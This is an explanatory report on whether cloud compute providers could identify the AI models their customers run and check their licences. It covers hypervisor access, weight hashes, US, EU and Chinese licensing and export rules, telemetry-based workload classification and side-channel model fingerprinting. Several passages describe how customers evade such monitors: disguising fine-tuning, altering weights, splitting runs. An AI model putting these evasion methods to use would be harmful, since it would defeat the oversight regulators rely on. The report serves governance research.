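# Cloud provider access to running AI models: identifying the model and checking its licence

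## Cloud machines, root access and the origin of the proposal

Most large AI models run on computers that the models' operators do not own. A company that wants to offer a chatbot, or run a model for its own staff, usually rents machines in data centres operated by a compute provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The provider knows who pays and how many machines they use, but by design and by contract it usually does not know which model the machines are running. Some researchers in AI governance have suggested that providers should check, at least for the largest deployments, and turn away models that lack a licence. Whether that could work depends partly on what an administrator with full control of a machine could learn about the model on it, and partly on whether customers and the law would tolerate an administrator who looked.

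The idea is attractive because so few firms host so many AI deployments. In *Deployment corrections*, a paper on how developers could withdraw a dangerous model after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) write that most AI deployments, particularly large ones, run on clusters that cloud providers own. They reason that serving many users takes a lot of hardware, that a large model needs more memory than one chip has, and that data centres usually sell computation more cheaply than anyone else can produce it.

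### Weights, accelerators and hashes

A trained model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. Two models can share an architecture (the same arrangement of arithmetic) and differ only in their weights, so identifying a model exactly requires recognising its weights or something that follows from them. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The program combines an input, such as a question or an image, with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce an answer.

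AI accelerators are chips that do this arithmetic quickly, and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. A node is a single computer in a data centre, with ordinary processors, memory and storage, and often several accelerators. Many linked nodes make a cluster. When a model goes into service, its weights load from storage into the accelerators' memory. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation are typically the only large things in that memory. The weights may be split across several accelerators. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 accelerator commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even this mid-sized model needs two. The largest models are spread over whole nodes.

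A cryptographic hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. Software distributors publish hashes so that users can confirm that a download matches the original, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, suggest doing the same for training datasets. A regulator could keep a list of hashes for licence checks without holding anybody's weights, but if a customer changed even one weight, the model's hash would no longer match the list.

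### Control inside the rented machine and beneath it

Root is the administrator's account on Linux, the operating system of most AI servers. Anyone with root access can read any file or program memory that the operating system manages, install or remove software, and edit the logs. In a cloud, "root access" is ambiguous because a rented machine usually has two layers, each with a different administrator.

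Providers generally use software called a hypervisor to divide a physical server into virtual machines, or instances. Each instance behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system and with its code and data isolated from the other instances. A customer who rents an instance normally gets root access, which lets them do anything inside it that the owner of a computer could do, but gives them no control over the hypervisor, the physical host or neighbouring instances. The provider normally has no login on the customer's operating system, but it controls the hypervisor, host, storage and network on which that system depends.

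"Giving the provider root access" could mean two things. The customer could create an administrator account for the provider inside the instance, where the provider could see named files and a list of running programs. Or the provider could use its existing privileges on the host to read the instance's memory and disks. The second method doesn't need the customer's help, and the customer might not notice it, but it yields raw data that someone has to interpret.

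Large AI customers often rent entire servers, for which Heim and colleagues describe two arrangements. The provider may keep a hypervisor on the server to supply security, networking and management tools, or it may offer "bare metal", which leaves all the software to the customer. A bare-metal provider still owns the hardware and controls its network, but it has no hypervisor through which to observe the server. Heim and colleagues consider even routine measurements of how busy the accelerators are difficult to collect in this case.

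The line between the layers also determines whose measurements can be trusted. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, assume that a dishonest cloud tenant controls the software it runs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware, so the provider's readings remain reliable. The assumption fails if the dishonest party operates the hardware, because it then controls the full software stack and could falsify the readings unless the chips themselves prevent it. A provider that runs its own models is in this position, so its root access gives an outside regulator no assurance. Customers also worry about the provider. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* recounts that cloud computing increased interest in hardware-based protection because someone other than the customer operates the hardware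 and has privileged access to the chip.

### Where the proposal came from

O'Brien and colleagues published their paper at the end of September 2023. It mainly covers the steps a developer can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous, from blocking particular users to full shutdown. These steps only work while the developer controls access to the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can do very little, but anyone running the model at scale still needs hardware. An appendix on compute providers discusses this case.

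The appendix lists several things a provider might do. It could report how much computation each customer uses, check the identity of large renters (for example, a new user who takes more than 1,000 chips for three months), keep a direct line to law enforcement, help trace an incident to a customer, and switch a model off. The present proposal originated in another item on the list, which is to ask or require users to register or license their models for large-scale inference. O'Brien and colleagues give this item a single line, adding in brackets that "verification and enforcement may be challenging". They later say that the ability to verify whether hosted models meet given standards would need further work. A footnote lists some of what an investigator would want to know about an openly available model, including whether it derives from another, who made the original and whether someone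 stole it. O'Brien and colleagues credit much of the appendix to unpublished work by Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

They also compare the provider with the host of an illegal website. The authorities can shut down the server of a site that sells drugs, even if the people behind it stay anonymous. The comparison is a better argument for shutdown than for licence checks. Anyone can visit a website and see what it sells, but a model in a private instance may answer only the customer's own programs, and its answers do not include a name that an outsider could rely on.

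In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should require providers to verify their clients' identities, as banks must. Such a scheme would identify customers but not what they run.

Heim and colleagues combined these pieces into a general account of the cloud provider as an intermediary between AI companies and regulators. They give the provider four roles: securing models and data against theft, keeping records of customers and their usage, verifying who customers are and what they do, and enforcing rules by restricting access to computing power. Airlines and banks already do similar work for the state; airlines, for example, check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding. They limit the account to "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, arguing that few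 firms build or deploy these models and that the burden on everyone else would be small. They also leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model, since customers of those services do not choose what runs on the hardware.

The licence check appears twice among their examples. Under verification, a provider might confirm that a deployed frontier system "has an adequate license or certification"; under enforcement, it might refuse to deploy an unlicensed model. They separately assess whether a provider could do each activity, drawing in part on interviews with six commercial providers.

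| Role | Activity | Feasibility according to Heim and colleagues in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protecting premises, infrastructure and networks | Feasible against low-end threats, in a supporting role |
| Record keeping | Keeping records on customers and their usage | Highly feasible |
| Verification | Confirming the customer's identity | Likely feasible for customers of large-scale compute |
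| Verification | Telling what type of task is running | Likely feasible for large-scale training and inference |
| Verification | Estimating how much computation a task uses | Feasible |
| Verification | Checking specific code or data | Not possible without directly observing customer code or data |
| Enforcement | Cutting off a customer's account | Highly feasible |
| Enforcement | Cutting off a particular model | Not possible without directly observing customer code or data; may become possible with some technical effort |

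The paper gives identifying "the specific model that was deployed" as one example of checking code or data. Both parts of the licence proposal, recognising the model and refusing it, therefore fall in the table's two worst-rated rows. The other rows rely on billing records and on measurements such as power draw and network traffic, most of which providers already collect.

The rating "not possible without directly observing" means that usage data cannot identify a model, but it leaves open that observation might. A provider with sufficient privileges could observe. Heim and colleagues rule this out because they judge that such access "is not acceptable", but their support for that judgement is fairly thin. They point to current practice, in which providers open customer data without permission only to keep the cluster healthy or when the law compels them. A statutory duty to check licences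 would legally compel providers, so the practice as described would not by itself prevent inspection. The case against inspection has to rest on its effects on privacy, trade secrets and security, some of which they discuss elsewhere in the paper, and on the limits that other laws set.

A milder version involves no inspection. Heim and colleagues suggest that before allowing a very large training run to start, a provider could ask the developer for proof that it had notified the government. A provider could ask for proof of a deployment licence in the same way. This is cheap and uses ordinary paperwork, but nothing ties the document to the weights in the machine, so a customer could present the licence for one model and run another.

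### What has changed since 2024

Heim and colleagues used the US Executive Order 14110 as their case study. The 2023 order required developers to report very large training runs and gave providers new duties to identify foreign customers. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order was revoked in January 2025, but still counts it as evidence that a government can administer such reporting rules.

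Research has also filled in parts of the table. Heim and colleagues left open whether a provider could still tell training from other work when the customer tries to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari tested this with 20 families of disguise and reached 98.2% accuracy overall, though results were much weaker in the hardest cases. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) draw similar distinctions from a chip's electricity supply, which an observer can measure without the operator's cooperation. All three studies classify the type of work and do not try to identify the model doing it.

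Work on the harder task, checking specific code or data, has focused on letting customers prove facts about their work without exposing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) develops this idea using confidential computing, in which protected hardware shields the work from the provider. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware receipts showing that a deployed model has already passed the required checks. Reuel and colleagues think hardware may be able to confirm exactly which model is in use but note that the necessary firmware is lacking, and Ansari still places the approach in his "requires R&D" category.

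Ansari's rating for enforcement looks too hopeful. He classes provider access control as deployable now and includes "refusing to deploy unlicensed models" in it, citing Heim and colleagues. But they applied "highly feasible" to cutting off accounts. They rated refusing a particular model separately, and far lower, since a provider has to recognise a model before it can refuse it. Ansari's discussion of access control offers no way to recognise one, so Heim and colleagues' 2024 judgement seems safer.

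A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), extends the intermediary argument from training to inference, the stage at which a licence check on running models would apply. The argument does not transfer easily, because large training runs come from a few identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while inference consists of many small, often automated requests, and the firm that serves a model is often not the one that trained it. Ansari lists a deployer who lies about which model is running as a separate threat. He also finds that the European, American and British compute thresholds he reviews attach duties to training and do not cover inference.

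Whether direct access is acceptable has become a legal question as well as a commercial one. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines it under the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches, and compares rules that would force providers to access customers' encrypted data to the older dispute over encryption backdoors.

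## What it means for a model to be licensed

A provider that has recognised the model on a customer's machine still has to find out whether the model is licensed, which can refer to at least three kinds of permission. A government can approve a model for release. It can also license the export of the model's weights, or foreigners' access to the model. And the owner can permit a customer to use the model, under copyright or a contract. A model may have one of these permissions and lack another. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Heim and colleagues settled which kind a provider should check.

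### Government approval

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also lets developers and agencies choose "trusted partners" who get a model early, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump, which Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and largely about measures such as safety audits.

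Practice has been stricter. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government now licenses models in all but name. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its main point. A cloud provider could have done little with the decision, though. The government published no criteria for it, and for twelve days only some customers had clearance to use GPT-5.6, so a provider that recognised the model would also have needed the list of partners.

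Members of Congress want to put such powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which Congress had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

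None of the three would override stronger state laws, so federal approval might not be enough in every state. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would have overridden those laws.

Much would depend on how the law defines its terms. In the July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, licences go to independent organisations that assess developers, not to models. The text defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. To "deploy" it means to make it available to a third party, so a company running a model only for its own staff would not be deploying it. Developers would have to publish a safety framework if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

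The July text is harder to apply to a customer who modifies someone else's model. The 10²⁶ count includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) "or other substantial modification", but the bill separately defines "substantial modification" as a change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, omits the word "fine-tuning" and counts only the original training and any "substantial modification". Under the bill's own definition, that might leave out ordinary fine-tuning. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria, and a provider asked to enforce it before then would have to guess how it applies.

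The European Union does not approve general-purpose models before release, but it can take them off the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a model's provider (the firm that puts it on the market, not the firm that rents out computers) to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Models on that list carry extra duties, but being listed does not mean they are approved. A host in Europe would therefore have to check whether a model had been restricted and could run it if it had not, whereas under a licensing law like MONITOR, a covered model would have to stop running if it was not on a list of licensed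 models.

China comes closest to having a list that a host could search. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or purely internal use. Operators of services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of filed models and services, along with their operators. The entries include nothing that would let anyone recognise a model's weights.

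Chinese hosting companies also carry out a simple licence check on websites. Rules from 2005 forbid them to connect a non-commercial site that has not filed with the industry ministry, so they ask for the filing before the site goes online. This shows that a state can make hosts check a register routinely. The check works because every site has a unique domain name that it cannot hide from visitors, whereas model weights have no equivalent identifier.

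### Export licences

Export law governs where a model goes and who may use it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the rule required licences to export or re-export the weights of the most advanced models, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues such licences.

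The rule covers few models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also leaves out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceed 10²⁶ operations. A closed model can therefore drop out of the rule when another developer releases a stronger open one. To apply the rule, a provider would need to identify the model and know how it compared with the best open model at the time.

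Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*. The law firm Pillsbury nevertheless advises exporters that the rule remains codified and legally in effect, so weights could be abroad without a licence the law still requires, and no official would object. The rule does add a "red flag" for cloud providers that help train a model with controlled weights for a firm with headquarters, or a parent company, in certain countries. Because this warning depends on where the customer is based and concerns training, it gives a provider no guidance on a finished model already in service.

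The government went further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and the company disputed that this justified a recall.

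The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the order was novel because Commerce treated an AI model as an item under export law and treated giving someone access to a model as an export. If the controlled item was the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, that would be a first. On this reading, a model can be "exported" every time a foreign user sends it a question, even if its weights never leave a data centre in Virginia.

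The controls lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June informing Anthropic that the models no longer needed a licence. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Commerce Department confirmed the change, and that Anthropic had agreed to take steps against misuse of Fable's hacking abilities.

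Even a host that could recognise models perfectly would have trouble enforcing an order like this one. The order depended on users' nationality, which the weights do not reveal and which a provider may not know even when it has identified its customer. The models themselves are also similar. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted. In June the order covered both, but if it had covered only Mythos 5, a check on the weights might not have distinguished the forbidden version from the permitted one.

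Greenberg Traurig also warns companies to look for indirect use of a model through internal tools, automated agents and other platforms that pass requests on. The model then runs elsewhere, so an inspection of the rented machines of a customer using it this way would find no weights to match.

### The owner's permission

A model's owner grants private licences. Owners of closed models rarely share the weights, so a copy on someone else's machine suggests either a special agreement or theft. Open-weight models come with a public licence, whose conditions often concern the customer's business more than the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, releases Kimi K2.5 under a permissive software licence with the added condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights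 from companies based in the European Union.

The legal force of these terms is also unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program rather than a person sets their values. If copyright does not protect them, the owner has to rely on contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it.

A dispute in March 2026 shows how an outsider can identify a model correctly and still misjudge its licence. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. A user noticed an identifier in the software's traffic pointing to Kimi K2.5, and critics accused Cursor of breaking the licence by not naming Kimi. Cursor confirmed the origin and conceded that it should have disclosed it at launch. It added that the base model accounted for only about a quarter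 of the computation used to make Composer 2. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, then said that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and provides tools for further training, as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

The critics were right about the model but had no access to the agreement, which was private. Fireworks was better placed because Cursor's permission came through its platform, and it knew which model it was hosting without having to inspect it. But Fireworks specialises in serving models, whereas a provider that rents out bare machines would normally have no part in such a deal and might never hear of it.

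### What a registry would have to contain

The table sets out what a provider could look up today under each regime.

| Permission | Who issues it | What it attaches to | What a provider could consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval before release (MONITOR Act, proposed) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | An advanced model, at release | Nothing yet |
| EU market restriction | European Commission | A general-purpose model, through the firm that markets it | Any restriction the Commission announces |
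| Chinese filing | Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | A public service and its operator | Published lists of names |
| US export licence for weights (not enforced) | BIS | Weights, destination and recipient | The exporter's own copy of the licence |
| US order of June 2026 (lifted) | Commerce Department | Two named models and the nationality of users | The letters to Anthropic and press reports |
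| Owner's permission | The owner | The customer, its use and sometimes its size or location | Public licence terms; private contracts only if a party shows them |

For a registry to serve all these purposes, each entry would need a way to recognise the weights, such as a hash, and a link to any parent model. Recognising modified copies is a separate technical problem. The entry would also have to state who may run the model, in which countries, for which users and with which safeguards switched on. It would need dates and prompt updates too, because a registry updated monthly could have missed the entire period of control during the June episode.

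The registry also has to account for models that require no licence. Most models are small, old or openly available, and none of the American proposals is aimed at them. A provider that treated every unlisted model as unlicensed would turn away many lawful customers, but if it treated them all as exempt, a customer could escape the check by altering a listed model until it no longer matched its registry entry. The provider therefore has to work out whether an unlisted model is large enough to need a licence, and the weights do not record how much computation was used to train it.

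The amount of computation used to train a model, even when known, can be a misleading guide to its abilities. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get advanced abilities from a model that stays under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using more computation when it answers. The first three start from existing models, so a registry would need to record which models each model was built from, as well as its size.

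Private contracts are hard to include in a shared register, since companies would object to publishing whom they license and on what terms. It would be more practical for the provider to ask the model's owner only whether this customer has permission to run this model. If the model is open-weight with conditions attached, the owner may not know either.

### One customised model under each meaning

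In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a Chinese developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights under the same terms as Kimi K2.5. A software company in California downloads them, trains the model further on its own data with another 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and rents machines in Ireland to run it for European businesses. The Irish data centre's operator wants to know whether the model is licensed.

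The United States does not require government approval today. The July FRONTIER text would not cover the model either, because 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations is about a third of its threshold. If Congress passed MONITOR, it would raise the questions of whether this model counts as advanced and whether an approval for the original extends to a customised version. China's filing rules do not apply, since nobody is offering the service to the public there. Any filing the developer has made in China concerns the developer's own service.

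European law applies because the customers are in the EU. The original model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the new responsible provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Here a third would be 10²⁵ operations, and the Californian company used less than a third of that, so the Chinese developer remains responsible for the model. (By Cursor's figures for Composer 2, Cursor would have easily exceeded the threshold.) The Irish operator therefore needs to know whether the Commission has restricted the original model and, if so, whether the restriction covers modified copies. The hash of the customised weights would not match anything on the Commission's list.

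The export question is easier because both versions were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the American control on weights, so no licence would be necessary even if Commerce enforced the rule. If the original were above the threshold, its published weights would still be exempt, but the customised weights are private, so the operator would have to find out how the rule treats private training on top of a public model. An order like the one of June 2026 could also name the model at any time, and the answer would then depend on who the users were.

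The remaining licence, the developer's own, allows the Californian company to modify the model and sell access to it, provided that the product shows the model's name once revenue passes $20 million a month. The operator in Ireland knows what the company pays in rent, but not its revenue, what appears on its customers' screens, or whether it has negotiated different terms. The operator could not learn any of this even by reading every weight in memory.

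## What usage data shows without opening the customer's machine

A provider could begin a licence check without opening any of the customer's files. Its bills, electricity meters and network switches already show each customer's activity, and the accelerators record how heavily they are used. This data is called telemetry. Workload classification uses it to tell what type of task is running, such as training or inference, and compute accounting uses it to estimate how much arithmetic the task takes.

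Telemetry ranges from a monthly bill to power readings taken several times a second, and finer data narrow the possibilities further.

| Data | What a provider can estimate | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | A ceiling on the computation done, and the largest model that would fit | Idle machines, compressed weights |
| Power and network traffic of a cluster | How many machines work together, and probably whether they train or serve a model | Mixed work, uneven demand |
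| Utilisation, memory use, power and temperature of each accelerator | Training or not, fairly reliably | Disguise, unfamiliar types of work |
| Detailed power or timing traces | The model's family, or one model from a short list | Models missing from the list, changed software or settings |

Usage data do not contain the model's weights, so they cannot show exactly which model is running. They also do not show whether anyone has licensed it.

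### Billing records

A bill shows the type of machine, the number rented and the hours, so a provider can calculate the most arithmetic a customer could have done. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, so a customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Large training runs often reach only about 40% of the chips' peak speed, which would bring the real figure close to 10²⁴. Eight-bit arithmetic would double the maximum, but it would still be below 10²⁵, the European threshold for systemic risk. The provider can therefore be sure that this customer did not train a model above that threshold on those machines in that month.

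The provider can tighten the estimate by measuring how busy the accelerators were instead of assuming they ran at full speed. The result is still an upper limit, because some of the operations belong to failed runs, tests or unrelated programs. Customers can also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the total. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a proposed method for detecting this works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

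A bigger problem for checking a running model's licence is that the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training. A provider's accounts can't show whether a model crosses them unless the provider also hosted the training and kept the records.

Usage data from inference accounts gives a rough idea of scale. A typical language model performs about two operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A customer who uses 10²¹ operations a day might be processing 7 billion tokens with a model of 70 billion weights, or 70 billion tokens with a model a tenth the size. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model.

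The hardware limits how large the customer's model can be. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, enough for 320 billion weights at two bytes each, or four times as many if the customer compresses them to half a byte each. The hardware doesn't set a minimum size, since the same server could hold eight copies of a small model. A small bill is no evidence that the customer's model is below a threshold, because one such server can run quite a large model.

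### Power and network traffic

The provider can learn more about how the machines are being used from electricity and network measurements. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step, exchanging corrections to the weights at regular intervals. They draw a lot of power for weeks and send little data to the outside world. Machines that serve a model to the public work in smaller groups, receive a constant stream of requests from the internet, and get busier when users are awake.

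Traffic between machines also helps the provider estimate the model's size. If 16 of a customer's 1,600 accelerators constantly exchange data with each other and rarely with any others, one copy of the model probably runs across those 16. The size of that group is a better guide to the model's size than the total number rented.

Inference also drew less power than training in measurements by Patel and colleagues in Microsoft's Azure data centres, which Rahman and Tajdari cite. But reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building advanced models, has made the two harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of answers and then adjusts its weights according to how good the answers were. Much of this training is therefore inference, and its power use may look like a mixture of both.

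### Readings from each accelerator

Early evidence on finer data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). Tang, Chen and colleagues published measurements from 3,430 training jobs that they had run and labelled themselves on an MIT research cluster with Nvidia V100 accelerators, a 2017 design. Seven sensor readings covered utilisation, memory, temperature and power. The jobs trained ten families of neural network, divided into 26 classes. One of their classifiers, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), picked the right class 93% of the time using one minute of data from the middle of a job. Accuracy was 82% using the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every model.

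Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy above 95% by summarising each job from start to finish instead of sampling part of it. This was good evidence at the time that data from simple sensors contains information about a model's architecture, but it is weak evidence about today's clouds because the networks were small, U-Net (a network for analysing images) accounted for about 42% of the jobs, and every job was a training run.

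The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs ran on several accelerators, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the 19,481 accelerator records at random into training and test sets. The test set could then include near-copies of training records from the same job.

In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari used newer hardware and asked a simpler question, whether an accelerator is training a model. They took nine readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia processor, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre accelerator. The inference runs included DeepSeek-V3. They used a random forest to classify the readings in 30-second stretches. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

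A day contains 2,880 such stretches, so if the errors were spread evenly, a three per cent error rate would produce nearly 90 false alerts a day on each accelerator an innocent customer used. A provider would have to judge each customer over a longer period, and even then, because violations are rare, many of the customers it flagged would be innocent.

The classifier can use a physical difference between inference and training. Inference passes each token forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. But a provider cannot count tokens, and a busy inference service may draw as much power as a slow training run. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic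 to memory traffic within the training range, so they rely on patterns over time rather than on any single reading.

They also spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier to see through the disguise. It always caught disguises of a kind it had already met. To test it on new ones, they left out one family of disguise at a time:

- On unfamiliar disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, it averaged 95.2%.
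- Its weakest result among these was 59%, against training that deliberately kept the accelerator underused.
- When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and trained only a small set of added weights, a common and cheap form of fine-tuning, detection fell to 43%.
- It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several accelerators at once.

Large training runs seem hard to hide, but light fine-tuning is much easier to conceal. This matters for licences because many derivative models are made by fine-tuning.

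Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they used at most eight accelerators, all in one server, and did not test services that answer many users at once. Large deployments, the main target of the licence proposal, are services of this kind. The categories they list for their training runs also do not include reinforcement learning.

Detailed readings can be hard for the provider to collect. When a customer rents an entire accelerator, Nvidia's driver normally runs inside the customer's operating system, and the readings go there. The provider then needs the customer to install a monitoring program, or must rely on what the server's management hardware can collect from outside, such as power and temperature. Memory use is also a weak guide to a model's size, because popular software for serving language models reserves most of the accelerator's memory at start-up, however large the model is.

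More detailed counters exist, but reading them can slow programs severely. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system distinguished families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy. Reading its 24 counters made programs take 13 to 54 times as long, so no provider could run it continuously on customers' machines.

### Telling which model is running

Security studies of side channels come closest to identifying a model. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as heat or a slight delay, that reveals something about a computation. Most of these studies test whether one cloud tenant could spy on another, and count identifying a model as a breach. Their results are still relevant to providers, since a provider has better access to the hardware than a neighbouring tenant does.

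*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models, using only power and temperature readings. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several "attention heads" that compute how parts of the input relate to one another. Bigger stacks use more power, and the steps of the calculation leave a recognisable pattern. The researchers made 100 two-minute recordings of each model on an Nvidia A40 data-centre accelerator, at seven readings a second.

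On average, the classifier named the right family 89% of the time for eight language models from four families and 84.75% of the time for eight image models. Accuracy hardly dropped when other programs ran on the same accelerator.

Once the family was known, the classifier identified the number of layers or attention heads with 100% accuracy, but it had only two candidates to choose from for Meta's translation models and four for Google's T5 models. The largest language model tested had about 3 billion weights, far fewer than the models that any licensing proposal targets.

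In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger barrier, Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which divides an accelerator into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and computing cores. They found that activity in one partition of an H100 still caused tiny delays in another. They made 300 three-second recordings of these delays for each of 20 language models.

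Their classifier scored 94.28% on F1, a measure that falls when the classifier misses a model or names the wrong one. For one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, they could infer the exact number of tokens in its answer 97.4% of the time.

For their method, Gu and colleagues assumed that the model handled a fixed number of requests at a time, such as one. They consider this realistic for a MIG partition but not for a large public service, which bundles many requests and is less likely to use partitions. The effect appeared on the H100 and H200, but the method could not identify models on the older A100 and A30.

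Other researchers have found leaks elsewhere in the hardware. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise several in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. They report that GhostAccess, a 2026 attack by Dan and colleagues that exploits memory shared between accelerator and processor, recognised AI workloads with over 99% accuracy. They do not say how many workloads it chose from, so the figure is hard to compare with the others. They also describe *Veiled Pathways*, a 2024 study in which an attacker identified a neighbour's language model from traffic on the link between accelerator and host. *NVBleed* (2025) reached 97.8% on a set of applications by observing traffic between accelerators, and found leaks between virtual machines on Google Cloud. On Nvidia's GH200, *PAGE404* (2026) achieved around 90% or better at telling programs apart, including language models.

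### From a short list to a whole cloud

These accuracy figures would not carry over to a commercial cloud. In the main tests of both Chaudhuri and Gu, every recording came from a model that the classifier had been trained on. Such a classifier can only output the names of those models, so if a customer ran a 21st model, Gu and colleagues' classifier would always misidentify it as one of its 20. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, holds more than two million, and companies keep many others private.

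A designer could let the classifier return "none of these" when the match is poor. This would require measuring how often it rejects unfamiliar models and how often it mistakenly rejects familiar ones. Accuracy on a closed list of models doesn't predict either rate.

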